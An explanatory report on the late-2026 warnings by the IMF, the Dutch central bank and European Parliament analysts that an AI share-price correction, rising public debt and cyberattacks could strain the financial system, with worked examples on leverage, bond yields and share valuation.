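# The November 2026 warnings by the IMF, the Dutch central bank and the European Parliament's analysts about AI and financial stability

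## Financial stability, market corrections and the AI investment boom

In October and November 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Dutch central bank (De Nederlandsche Bank, or DNB) and a unit of the European Parliament's staff warned that a fall in the share prices of companies tied to artificial intelligence (AI) could harm the financial system. All three also named cyberattacks and high public debt as risks. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *DNB warns AI, cyberattacks and debt could rock financial system* that DNB saw the main danger in several shocks happening at once. The Parliament's analysts focused mainly on AI and public debt, according to Προκοπίου (2026) in *Ευρωκοινοβούλιο*, published in the Cypriot newspaper Philenews.

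### What financial stability means

People use the financial system to save, borrow, invest, make payments and insure against losses they could not bear alone. DNB's *Risks for the financial system* adds that people tend to take these services for granted. *Financial stability* is the ability of banks, markets and payment systems to keep providing them after a shock. The European Central Bank (ECB) page *Financial stability* defines it more formally as a condition in which the system can withstand shocks and "the unravelling of financial imbalances", such as a build-up of debt that borrowers cannot carry.

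Denmark's central bank, Nationalbanken, similarly says that even during a crisis, customers with sound projects must be able to borrow and everyone must be able to make and receive payments (*Globale risici understreger behovet for at fastholde robustheden i den finansielle sektor*, 2026). By this standard, a financial system can be stable while prices swing widely and some investors lose a lot of money.

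### When a fall in share prices becomes a crisis

Suppose a saver has put €10,000 of her own money into shares and the market drops by 30%, leaving her €3,000 poorer. She may put off buying a car, and if millions of people do the same, the economy slows. But because she didn't borrow to invest, no lender loses money, and she can still use her bank card.

A crisis also requires borrowers who cannot pay, institutions that must sell, or payments that stop. Borrowing is the most common link between falling prices and a crisis. *Leverage* is the use of borrowed money to hold assets, and it enlarges both gains and losses. If the saver adds €40,000 of borrowed money to her €10,000, she holds €50,000 of shares. A 10% fall now costs her half of her own money, and a 20% fall costs her all of it. After a 30% fall, she has €35,000 of shares against a debt of €40,000, and her lender bears part of the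 loss.

When asset prices fall, lenders usually ask for more collateral (assets pledged against a loan), and a borrower without spare cash has to sell. Those sales push prices down further, and other investors who have borrowed then face the same demand. Even an investment fund with no debt can be forced to sell if it promises to repay investors within days and many ask for their money at once.

Large enough losses can spread to a bank. If they use up its capital, other banks stop lending to it, depositors withdraw their money, and firms with accounts there may be unable to pay wages. A cyberattack can also stop payments, even if asset prices don't fall.

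Many investors in shares and company debt are *non-banks*, which are financial firms other than banks, such as investment funds, hedge funds, insurers, pension funds and private lenders. A Dutch pension fund that owns American technology shares is one example. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, the ECB judged that a correction in AI-related assets would not have a material direct effect on euro-area banks, but that losses could reach them through their strong links with non-banks.

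Asset prices can fall without a crisis, as they did in the spring of 2026. Tobias Adrian, who directs the IMF's Monetary and Capital Markets Department, presented the IMF's *3Q Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) that April. He said that war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices and borrowing costs and pushed down the prices of riskier assets, but that markets had stayed orderly. He was concerned about the vulnerabilities that could turn such stress into wider instability.

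### Corrections, valuations, yields and fiscal space

By convention, a *correction* is a fall in share prices of 10% or more from a recent high. Central banks often use the word more loosely for any marked fall in prices, so a warning of a correction does not necessarily refer to a fall of a particular size.

*Valuation* is the price of a share, or of a whole market, relative to its earnings or another measure of worth. A share that costs €100 in a company that earns €4 per share each year trades at 25 times earnings. Buyers accept a high multiple when they expect profits to grow. If they come to expect less growth and will pay only 15 times earnings, the price drops to €60, even if the company's earnings haven't changed. AI valuations carry this risk because, according to the ECB, they depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

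Governments and companies also borrow by selling bonds. A *bond yield* is the annual return a buyer earns on a bond at its current price, and it rises when the price falls. For example, a bond that will pay €1,030 in one year yields 3% at a price of €1,000 and about 4% at €990. The same rise in yields lowers the prices of long bonds much more. A ten-year bond with a face value of €1,000 and a yearly payment of €30 would lose about €81 of its value. Rising yields therefore make new borrowing more expensive and cause losses for existing bondholders. Long-term government yields have reached their highest levels in two decades, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026), a summary of the ECB's November review.

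*Fiscal space* is a government's room to borrow or spend more without endangering its access to credit. A government with modest debts can borrow to support firms and the unemployed in a recession, but lenders may demand a higher yield from one that already owes more than a year's national income. In the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), its banking supervisors told euro-area finance ministers that financial firms need enough capital of their own to absorb losses, because higher public debt limits what governments can do in a future shock. Finanstilsynet, the Norwegian financial supervisor, has likewise warned that high debt and large deficits weaken countries' ability to cushion a downturn.

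### Why AI needs so much money before it earns any

An AI developer pays much of the cost of a model before the model earns anything, because training it takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Answering customers' requests then takes more chips. The chips are housed in data centres, which need land, buildings, cooling and a connection to the electricity grid, and can take years to plan and build. Companies must therefore commit money based on a guess about demand several years ahead, and those that wait for proof risk losing customers to a rival that already has the capacity. Much of the building is done by the *hyperscalers*, the technology companies that run the largest data centres, chiefly Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They use the capacity themselves and rent it to others.

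The income, if it comes, arrives over years in which the chips age and newer ones do the same work more cheaply. A data centre might cost €10 billion, of which the owner borrows €8 billion. If it brings in €3 billion a year after running costs and its equipment lasts five years, it earns €15 billion and can repay the lenders. At €1.5 billion a year it earns only €7.5 billion, so the owner loses its entire €2 billion stake and the lenders are €0.5 billion short even before interest. Real companies face the same timing problem, and some sell bonds in euros to bridge what Xinhua's summary of the ECB review calls a "funding gap". The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reported from the same review that AI infrastructure is increasingly funded by debt, so a change in investor sentiment could spread losses beyond the share market.

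### What the institutions do and what power they have

None of the bodies that issued the warnings can order a technology company to build fewer data centres or order investors to pay less for its shares. Their powers over the rest of the financial system differ considerably.

The IMF has 191 member countries. It lends to governments in crisis, provides technical help and training, and monitors economic policy, which it calls surveillance. The IMF's *Economic Surveillance* describes the twice-yearly *Global Financial Stability Report* as part of this monitoring. The report's views are those of the IMF staff who write it and not necessarily those of the IMF's Executive Directors or the governments they represent, according to a notice in the *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025). Members are free to ignore the IMF's advice, but those that do can still lose access to IMF loans and financial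 markets, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2018), a group that scrutinises the IMF and the World Bank. That pressure comes mainly from reports on single countries, and less from surveys of world markets.

DNB is an independent central bank, a supervisor and a resolution authority, which deals with failing banks, according to its *Mission and tasks*. It can require financial institutions to strengthen their *buffers*, the capital that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. A bank with €100 of loans and €8 of capital can lose €8 before it owes more than it owns. DNB also chairs the Dutch Financial Stability Committee and publishes a stability report every six months.

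The ECB sets interest rates for the euro area. Since 2014 it has also been the central supervisor of the area's more than 2,000 banks, according to EUR-Lex's *European Systemic Risk Board*. It also has a say in *macroprudential policy*, which consists of rules, such as capital buffers, meant to protect the financial system as a whole and not only single firms. National authorities usually decide on these measures first, but the ECB reviews them and can impose stricter ones on banks if it finds them too weak. Protections against system-wide risk are less developed for non-banks, as EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) noted in its account of the November review. The ECB's strongest powers therefore apply to banks, which it considers less exposed to AI than non-banks.

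The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the EU's whole financial system, including non-banks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. When the ESRB finds such a risk significant, it can issue a warning or recommend a remedy, including new legislation. Its General Board needs two thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation or make a warning public. According to the ESRB's *Recommendations*, the recipient of a recommendation, which may be a government, a supervisor or the European Commission, must act on it or explain why it has not. Banco de España's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)* notes that the ESRB has no binding powers over its member institutions.

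The European Parliament's Economic Governance and EMU (Economic and Monetary Union) Scrutiny Unit briefs members of parliament and has no supervisory role. Bressanelli (2022), in a study the unit published under an earlier name, describes its job as providing expertise to committees that shape legislation and scrutinise EU policy. The unit has long covered banking union, the EU's shared system for supervising banks and handling their failures, as a collection of briefings from the European Parliament (2017) shows. Any influence it has comes through the members who read its work, vote on financial laws and question officials such as Claudia Buch, the ECB's top banking supervisor, at public hearings.

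These bodies share data and discuss the same risks in the same meetings. The president of the ECB chairs the ESRB, the governors of national central banks vote on its board, and DNB also takes part in the IMF's work. When several of them issue similar warnings within a few weeks, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers would be.

### How a risk warning differs from a forecast

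A forecast is a judgment about what is likely to happen. For example, "The economy will grow by 1.2% next year" is a forecast that can be checked a year later. A stability report describes weak points in the financial system and what could go wrong if a shock hit them, usually without giving a probability.

DNB's report covers developments that "could potentially affect" financial stability in the Netherlands, according to the web page for DNB's *Financial Stability Report Spring 2026* (2025). The title of DNB's November 2026 press release, *Samenloop risico's maakt financieel stelsel kwetsbaarder* (2026), means that a confluence of risks is making the financial system more vulnerable, which describes the system's condition without predicting an event. The ECB wrote in its November review that a shift in the AI narrative "could trigger an abrupt market repricing", but this leaves open how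 likely the shift is. The ECB also described banks in that review as strongly positioned to absorb shocks, which is compatible with its warning about repricing.

There are practical reasons for leaving out the number. Financial crises are rare, so any estimate would rest on few cases, and a central bank that published a high estimate might trigger the selling it feared. A supervisor also does not need a precise figure to act, because even a small chance of a very large loss can justify a bigger buffer.

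Olaf Sleijpen, president of the Dutch central bank, warned in May 2026 that a market correction had become more likely (NL Times, 2026). This compares the present with the recent past, and investors cannot infer from it alone when prices will fall or how far.

Neither a calm year nor a crash settles whether a stability warning was well reasoned, since prices may fall for other reasons. The warning's claims about the present are easier to check, such as how much AI companies have borrowed, who holds the debt and how much capital the holders have. The fact that an authority issued a warning is less informative, because DNB and the ECB look for risks in the assessments they publish every six months, and an authority can expect more blame for missing a crisis than for warning of one that never comes.

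## What the IMF, DNB and the European Parliament's analysts said

The IMF published its *Global Financial Stability Report* on 13 October 2026, and its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, discussed AI again several times in November. The Parliament's analysts released their paper on 23 November, and DNB issued its warning the next day.

### The IMF's report of 13 October

The IMF released the report in Bangkok, during its annual meetings with the World Bank. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), a summary on the IMF's blog, lists three growing risks: a market correction driven by AI, a sharper rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. According to *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升* (后, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the IMF chose these by weighing how likely each was to cause a shock and how badly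 markets would suffer. Any of them could soon cause turmoil and a sudden tightening of financial conditions, in which borrowing becomes more expensive and more difficult.

The prices of AI-related assets could fall if AI investment or profits weaken, or prove less lasting than investors assume. The IMF sees growing evidence that AI may need less capital than expected and that its economic benefits may fall short, according to Hedgeweek's *IMF warns of AI correction and rising bond yields*, which relayed a Reuters report. Cheaper AI would help customers but hurt companies that have borrowed to build data centres, because they might end up with more capacity than they can sell. Court rulings on AI could also unsettle markets.

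The IMF expects leverage, concentrated holdings and *circular financing* to deepen any fall. In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. According to Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, Jason Wu of the IMF warned that such deals could deliver a "triple whammy". In their blog post, Wu and Vamvakidis explain that trouble at a company that had received such investment would lower the revenue others expect from it, the value of their stakes in it, and the value of the debt behind the deals.

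Renewed inflation or worries about public finances could make government bond yields jump. Higher yields would also hurt AI shares, because investors pay less for distant profits when safe bonds offer a higher return. A cyberattack on a large bank, payment system, cloud provider or software platform could interrupt payments, trading or access to deposits far beyond the first victim. Vamvakidis and Wu expect the most advanced AI models to speed up both attacks and defences.

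According to the IMF, none of these risks necessarily threatens financial stability on its own. They would become systemic if existing weaknesses amplified them enough to hurt lending and, with it, the wider economy. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), a dispatch by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported the same condition. The IMF also noted that the companies at the centre of the AI boom have made good profits so far, which has eased the pressure on their valuations. It considers households an unlikely source of systemic risk because they have reduced their debt burdens in recent years and become wealthier, although a fall in share prices might lead them to spend less.

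The IMF also tested banks against a hypothetical downturn with an energy price shock, higher inflation and bond yields, and an AI-led market correction. Banks as a whole withstood it, but those holding 22% of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The increase does not necessarily mean that banks have become weaker, because a harsher scenario would also raise the share.

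### Georgieva's remarks in November

On 5 November, American share indices had their largest one-day fall since April 2025. Analysts blamed the results of the US midterm elections and long-standing worries about overinvestment in AI, according to 第一财经's *IMF总裁：各国央行需考量AI驱动增长或放缓* (2026). The next day, at the IMF's headquarters in Washington, Georgieva said that concern about high valuations and the economy's dependence on AI investment was affecting markets around the world, and that the volatility would probably continue.

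She advised central banks that day to allow for a possible slowdown in AI-driven growth when they decide how to fight inflation. AI spending supports growth in some economies but also adds to inflation, she noted in remarks covered by EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown* (2026). If a central bank raises interest rates to contain inflation, the higher rates could therefore take effect just as the boom ends.

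Ten days later, EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026) reported Georgieva's sharper warning that a loss of investor confidence could weaken growth and threaten financial stability. She was milder in a Bloomberg Television interview in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026), she did not see a major correction at that point but expected "perhaps a little bit more". She said enthusiasm for AI had been "way too high" and a further fall would bring the market to a more sustainable position. She put circular financing at about $1 trillion, and its rapid growth and shift from equity to debt worried her more than its size.

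Georgieva used the word "correction" loosely. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the American Nasdaq exchange, had lost just over 4% since the start of the month. It was heading for its worst November since 2008, according to 凤凰网's *纳指暴跌后IMF再补刀：调整还没完* (2026). A 4% fall is well short of the 10% that conventionally defines a correction, although the index may have been further below its peak.

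Her forecast is compatible with the October report's warning, because a small fall can be the most likely outcome while a large one remains possible. Welcoming a small fall also makes some sense, since lower prices leave less to lose later and discourage borrowing against inflated shares. But this holds only if the fall stays small and does not force heavily indebted investors to sell.

Georgieva conservatively estimated that AI could add 0.5 percentage points to global growth, and said 2026 was the first year in which AI had materially changed that growth. She was not predicting that AI would fail.

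The IMF made its November statements in remarks and interviews. It does not appear to have published a new staff document on the subject that month, so the October report remains the fullest account of its reasoning. In *The IMF's Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks*, an interview published on 26 November (Jeffery, 2026), Adrian named AI as one of several concerns, along with strained public finances, leverage, geopolitics and tokenisation (recording ownership of assets as digital tokens).

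### DNB's claim about coinciding shocks

DNB published its warning on Tuesday, 24 November. In his statement, Sleijpen said the main systemic risk was a "potentially dangerous confluence of shocks", such as cyberattacks, a stock market correction and the impact of higher interest rates. He added that governments have little fiscal space, which makes setbacks harder to absorb and lets shocks spread faster and more widely, as Gore-Langton reported.

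Shocks that a bank could survive separately can make it insolvent if they coincide. Suppose a bank has €8 of capital for every €100 of loans, and that a fall in share prices, a rise in interest rates and a cyberattack would each cost it €3. A supervisor who examined each shock separately would find the bank safe, and it could even survive any two with €2 left. But if all three strike before it can rebuild its capital, it will owe €1 more than it owns.

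The danger depends on how likely the shocks are to occur together. If each had a 10% chance of occurring in a given year, independently of the others, all three would occur in the same year about once in a thousand years. The danger is much greater if one shock makes another more likely. Higher interest rates make falling share prices more likely, because higher yields reduce what investors will pay for future profits.

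The link with cyberattacks is weaker. An attack during a market fall would do extra damage, because investors might be unable to trade or to send collateral on time, but a fall in share prices does not cause an attack. AI progress could even push the two risks in opposite directions. Rapid progress would support the prices of AI companies while giving attackers better tools, and disappointing progress would hurt those prices while limiting improvements in attackers' tools. Disappointing progress would not remove the risk of cyberattacks, however, because attackers can already use existing models.

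Sleijpen's point about fiscal space applies even if there is only one shock. DNB noted that governments have less money to spare for a new crisis than they had during the coronavirus pandemic.

The IMF's stress test combined higher yields with an AI correction, so it gives some idea of how banks would cope with a combination of shocks. It supports a moderate version of Sleijpen's claim: most of the banking system would withstand both, but a sizeable part would fall short of its capital requirements. The scenario, as described, did not include a cyberattack, one of Sleijpen's three examples.

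DNB put Dutch exposure to AI investment at about €13.5 billion, a relatively limited amount. It was more worried that leverage and complex financial structures could spread losses quickly and unpredictably.

DNB also warned about dependence on a few companies, though it is unclear which ones it meant. Gore-Langton wrote that only a small number of cybersecurity companies protect financial institutions. Other authorities have described a wider problem. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić named "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers", and Vamvakidis and Wu included cloud providers and software platforms among the firms whose failure could spread. DNB may have meant IT suppliers in general, which would fit these statements better, or it may have meant only security firms. The difference matters for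 supervisors because a bank that hires a second security firm gains little protection if both firms run on the same cloud service.

### The briefing for Lagarde's hearing

The Economic Governance and EMU Scrutiny Unit published its analysis on Monday, 23 November. The unit wrote it to prepare members of the European Parliament for a public hearing with Christine Lagarde a week later. Lagarde, the president of the ECB, was due to appear as chair of the ESRB. Προκοπίου reported that it would be her last hearing in that role.

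The analysts found that risks to financial stability in Europe had increased. Their main concerns were high valuations of AI investments, pressure in government bond markets and growing links between banks and non-banks. They also counted cyberattacks among the most important risks. They drew much of their argument from other institutions, crediting the IMF with the three triggers and with the view that concentrated investment, leverage and interlinked financing could worsen a fall in AI asset prices and spread it to other assets.

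On public debt they also drew on the ESRB, which had pointed to the effect of higher energy prices and inflation on governments that must soon refinance their debt. The risk is greatest for countries that have shortened the average maturity of their debt, because they must refinance more of it at current rates. When rates rise, a government that borrows for two years at a time starts paying the higher rate sooner than one that has borrowed for ten.

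The warning came from the European Parliament's analysts, although the newspaper's headline attributed it to the Parliament itself. The Parliament takes a position when its members vote, usually on a resolution or a law, but its staff can publish a briefing without a vote. The analysis therefore does not commit any member or political group to its conclusions. It is best read as a guide to questions that members might ask Lagarde.

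Lagarde appeared before the committee on 30 November, according to the ECB's *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs* (2026). Few press accounts describe what she said there, but two statements she made earlier that month show how she saw the same risks.

On 6 November, Lagarde (2026) answered a letter from two members of the Parliament, Eero Heinäluoma and Jonás Fernández. She wrote that hyperscalers' bond sales in euros had so far not significantly affected EU governments' borrowing costs. The sales had raised the companies' own borrowing costs but had only small, temporary effects on similar corporate bonds. But she expected AI companies to borrow much more in the coming years and called the effect on bond yields uncertain.

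Two weeks later, Lagarde called cyber threats amplified by AI her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). Members who relied on the briefing might have expected her to put AI valuations or public debt first.

### How the warnings compare

| | IMF report, 13 October | Georgieva, 19 November | Parliament's analysts, 23 November | DNB, 24 November |
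|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Disappointing AI investment or profits, a jump in bond yields, or a cyberattack | Excessive enthusiasm for AI | The IMF's three triggers, with more attention to public debt | Several shocks at once |
| **Severity** | Systemic if existing weaknesses amplify the shock | A small further fall, with a risk to stability from circular financing | Losses could spread from AI to other assets | Shocks could spread faster and wider because governments have little fiscal space |
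| **Likelihood** | Rising | A little more correction expected, but no major one | Increased risks | No estimate in Sleijpen's statement |
| **Main audience** | Governments, central banks and investors worldwide | Investors and the public | Members of the European Parliament | Dutch financial institutions and European governments |

Only Georgieva forecast how share prices would move. A later fall of a few per cent would confirm her forecast but would be weak evidence for or against the other warnings.

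DNB's warning is the hardest to test. A single large fall in AI shares would test the IMF's account. If leverage is as dangerous as the IMF believes, the fall should force borrowers to sell and cause losses for lenders. DNB's Sleijpen saw the main danger in a combination of events that may not occur for decades, even if he is right about its effects.

The warnings differ in tone partly because they were meant for different audiences. The IMF addresses countries with very different financial systems, so it describes general weaknesses and leaves each government to judge its own. Georgieva spoke on television while markets were falling, and stronger words from the head of the IMF might have added to the selling. DNB supervises many of the firms it was addressing and wants them to prepare, for example by holding crisis drills.

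### How far the warnings depend on one another

The Parliament's analysis adds the least independent evidence, because it repeats what the IMF, the ECB and the ESRB had already found. Lagarde leads both the ECB and the ESRB, so members who used the briefing to question her were relying partly on her own institutions' work. The briefing is no less useful to them for that, but it should not count as separate evidence for what the IMF and the ECB found.

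DNB's warning overlaps with the ECB review of 18 November. The ECB prepared the review with the Financial Stability Committee of the European System of Central Banks, which consists of the ECB and the national central banks of all EU countries, including DNB. Denmark's central bank, Nationalbanken, belongs to the same system, although Denmark has kept its own currency. On 1 December, it also named rising public debt in large economies, extensive exposure to AI and a high risk of destructive cyberattacks. The lists are similar partly because of this shared work.

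Each of the main institutions still did some analysis of its own. The IMF examined 14 circular financing deals and ran the global stress test. The ECB studied how bond sales by large technology companies affect European borrowers, and DNB estimated Dutch exposure to AI. These findings cover different parts of the financial system, so an error in one would not necessarily undermine the others.

The institutions also differ on some points, which suggests that they did not just copy one another. Alongside AI valuations and public debt, the IMF lists cyberattacks, while the ECB's overview lists geoeconomic tensions such as trade disputes. The ECB covers cyber risk elsewhere in its review. The IMF says that a surge in AI-related borrowing may compete with government bonds for investors' money, but Lagarde's letter reports no significant effect of this kind in the euro area so far. Both can be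 right, since the IMF was describing a possible effect and Lagarde was describing what had happened in one market.

Their judgments about AI valuations are less independent than their data on banks and bonds. They all start from the same share prices and the same public information about company profits and orders. If that information is misleading, they could all make the same mistake. Circular financing can make the information misleading, because a supplier's sales can look strong when the supplier has helped to pay for them. The ECB acknowledges in its review that such deals make the underlying demand for AI "hard to gauge".

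## Whether expected AI profits justify share prices

All the warnings are based on the premise that buyers of AI shares are paying for profits the companies have not yet earned. Buyers of any share do this to some extent, so the premise doesn't show that AI shares are overpriced. Whether they are overpriced depends on how large the profits turn out to be, when the companies earn them and what return investors want for waiting.

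### How a share price depends on expected profits

A share entitles its owner to part of the company's future payouts to shareholders. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year will pay about $93 today for $100 due in one year, and about $46 for $100 due in ten years. The share is worth the sum of its future payouts, each discounted in this way.

If payouts grow at the same rate forever, the sum reduces to a short formula:

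P = D / (r − g)

Here P is the share price, D is the payout expected over the next year, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is the yearly growth rate of the payouts. The first payout adds D/(1 + r) to the price, and each later payout adds (1 + g)/(1 + r) times as much as the one before. As long as g is smaller than r, these amounts shrink and add up to D/(r − g). The formula therefore suits only a growth rate that a company could sustain indefinitely. An AI developer whose sales double every year will eventually have to grow more slowly, and its share price depends heavily on when that happens.

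Suppose investors require an 8% annual return and expect payouts to grow 5% a year. The share price is then next year's payout divided by 0.03, or 33.3 times that payout. If investors come to expect 4% growth but next year's payout is unchanged, the price falls 25%, to 25 times the payout. If they also start to require an 8.5% return, the price falls to 22.2 times the same payout, 33% below where it began.

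The effect is large because r and g are close together. If expected growth were 2%, the same one-point cut would lower the price by only 14%. A fast-growing company's share price also depends more on payouts in the distant future. With r at 8% and g at 5%, about three quarters of the price comes from payouts more than ten years away, and nobody has good evidence about AI profits in the late 2030s.

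The required return r is the yield on a safe government bond plus an extra return for risk. It can rise because bond yields rise, as they have in 2026, but it could also rise because AI succeeds. ECB economists made this second argument on the bank's blog in August, and Longport's *ECB Study* summarised it. While a technology is new, the uncertainty mostly concerns single companies, and investors can protect themselves by owning many of them. Once the whole economy relies on the technology, a problem with it hurts nearly every company at once. This risk "cannot be hedged through diversification", so investors demand a higher return, and share prices may fall even though the technology works.

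Under the same formula, uncertainty about growth can also raise prices in the early phase. At a required return of 8%, a share is worth 25 times its payout if growth is 4% and 50 times if growth is 6%. If both rates are equally likely, the average is 37.5 times, more than the 33.3 times that investors would pay for certain growth of 5%. This extra value disappears for most companies as the uncertainty fades.

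The effect of AI's success on share prices depends on how much it raises r and g. If r rises from 8% to 8.5% and g stays at 5%, the price falls by 14%. If g also rises, to 5.5%, the price doesn't change. Success wouldn't necessarily lower AI share prices, but because it could, a fall would be weak evidence that the technology had failed.

### What the valuation measures show

Because nobody can observe g, investors usually compare prices with earnings. The *forward price-to-earnings ratio* divides a share's price by the earnings analysts expect over the next twelve months. The *cyclically adjusted* ratio, or CAPE, divides it by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, so that one unusually good or bad year doesn't distort the result.

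The two measures give conflicting results for late 2026. The forward ratio of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, was 17.7 on 5 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). This was its lowest level since November 2023, below the averages for the past five years (19.8) and ten years (19.1) and almost equal to the fifteen-year average (17.6). Yet the American CAPE was close to its historical peak in August, according to *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), the ECB blog post containing the argument about required returns.

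Some of the gap may come from the dates, since share prices dropped sharply on 5 November. Most of it probably arises because the forward ratio uses expected earnings, while CAPE uses average earnings over the past decade. For example, a company might have earned an average of $4 per share over the past decade and expect to earn $8 next year. At a share price of $150, its forward ratio is about 19 and its CAPE is 37.5. That price is ordinary if earnings stay at $8, but very high if they fall back to $4.

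Analysts' earnings estimates for the S&P 500 rose by 34% in 2026 while prices rose by only 7%, so the forward price-earnings ratio, now 17.7, must have started the year at about 22. That fall is only as reliable as the new estimates. If the estimates returned to their January level, today's prices would be almost 24 times expected earnings, and they would have to fall by a quarter to bring the ratio back to 17.7.

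An index-wide ratio also doesn't show differences between companies. In November 2025 the largest technology companies made up 31.1% of the S&P 500's value but earned only 20.8% of its profits, according to ECB figures in MEXC's *Big Tech's valuation to earnings gap raises serious valuation concerns* (2025). A dollar of their earnings therefore cost about 70% more than a dollar earned elsewhere in the index. If their earnings grew 10% a year faster than everyone else's, their share of profits would take almost six years to match their share of the index's value. Sustaining that growth is demanding, though several of these companies have done so for longer.

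Using more recent figures for a slightly different group, Furman (2026) calculated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that seven companies central to the AI build-out account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. These numbers imply that the seven now make up roughly a quarter of the market, up from about 13%. If their shares fell by a third, as in the example above, and no others moved, an investor who owned the whole market would lose about 8%.

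In its November review, the ECB called this "extreme market concentration", as quoted in Xinhua's summary. Savers with broad funds hold large stakes in a few companies without having chosen to, so concentration increases their losses if investors are wrong about those companies, though it doesn't show that prices are too high.

### The case that prices are too high

Two days before the review came out, ECB Vice-President Vujčić also warned of a sudden repricing in a Frankfurt speech. According to The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026), he considers valuations increasingly hard to justify.

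The simplest argument for his view starts with company spending. Furman put American spending on data centres and their equipment at 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, or about $440 billion a year. An investor who wants 8% a year from equipment that lasts five years must earn back about a quarter of its cost each year. One year's extra spending must therefore bring in about $110 billion a year after running costs. If companies keep spending at this rate for five years, they will need about $550 billion a year, or 1.6% of current American output. Buildings last longer than chips, which lowers the figure. But $550 billion would give investors only an ordinary return on that spending, and people buying shares in companies that have already tripled in value are counting on more than that.

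Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, used an economic model to study the same question. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), big technology companies are investing about $1 trillion in AI, and productivity in the AI sector may need to nearly triple to justify it. Otherwise, the investment could become the largest misallocation of capital in history. Productivity in the economy as a whole would need to rise much less. Wachter's model derives the figure from the companies' investment plans by calculating how big a boom would make those plans sensible.

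This shows what the companies would have to believe if they were investing for profit alone, but they may have other motives. A company that fears losing its customers to a rival might invest even if it expects a poor return, because not investing could be worse. Oninvest's *Fear of lost profits led to inflated valuations of bigtechs, ECB confident* reported that the ECB made a similar point about investors, blaming inflated technology valuations on a fear of missing out on profits.

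Cheaper rivals could keep profits low even if AI becomes very useful. Suppose a developer sells $100 of AI services that cost it $70 to provide. If a competitor with a similar model forces it to cut prices by 15%, its profit halves from $30 to $15, and its customers save the difference. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download add to this pressure, because any cloud company can then offer the model without having paid to train it. The IMF said in October that AI may need less capital than expected, which would also push profits down by making it cheaper for competitors to enter.

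Current earnings are also flawed evidence, because strong earnings during a building boom are partly a result of the boom. When a chip maker sells $10 billion of chips that cost $4 billion to make, it reports the $6 billion profit at once. The cloud company that buys them spreads the cost over, say, five years, deducting $2 billion from its profit each year. Together, the two companies report $4 billion more profit in the first year, before any customer has paid for the AI services that the chips will provide. If the cloud company then stops ordering, the chip maker no longer earns this profit, but the cloud company's yearly deductions continue.

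### The case that profits will support prices

Optimists can point to the same earnings figures. Profits of S&P 500 companies are on track to grow by more than 30% in 2026, according to estimates by the consultancy Capital Economics in MarketWatch's *This is the biggest threat to the AI-powered bull market* (2026). Profits rarely grow this fast except just after a recession. Unlike in a typical bubble, profits grew faster than share prices in 2026, and at the start of November investors were paying less for each dollar of expected earnings than they had in January.

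The accounting effect of chip sales explains only part of this. The largest technology companies also earn money from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services, which would survive a slump in AI. According to Oninvest, an ECB spokesperson called valuations questionable but said the bank did not see a bubble in principle. The spokesperson described AI companies as highly profitable and diversified, with strong revenue growth and little debt, unlike the unprofitable start-ups that led the rally before 2000. The point about debt has since become weaker, because the ECB's November review says AI-related firms are continuing to add debt to their balance sheets.

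Demand for AI is also growing quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast and already accounted for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output. It also found that consumers and firms were adopting AI rapidly, although most firms did not yet use it intensively or at all. An optimist would see those firms as plenty of room for sales to grow.

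Carollo and colleagues also discuss whether AI is a *general-purpose technology*, one that spreads widely, leads to further inventions and keeps improving. AI appears to meet all three conditions. Such technologies can raise productivity for many years, which would justify a higher g than investors would normally accept. AI models are improving rapidly, and each improvement lets companies automate work that they previously could not. A developer that could once sell only a writing aid can charge much more for a system that completes a day of programming.

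In July, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, said that businesses were using only a small part of what existing models could do. He estimated that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to use AI and had become much more productive, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article in Yicai (冯, 2026). Most had not yet adopted it on a large scale, and others had become temporarily less productive because they had hired people to experiment with it. If the other firms eventually catch up with the leading 10%, large gains could follow today's weak results, even without better models.

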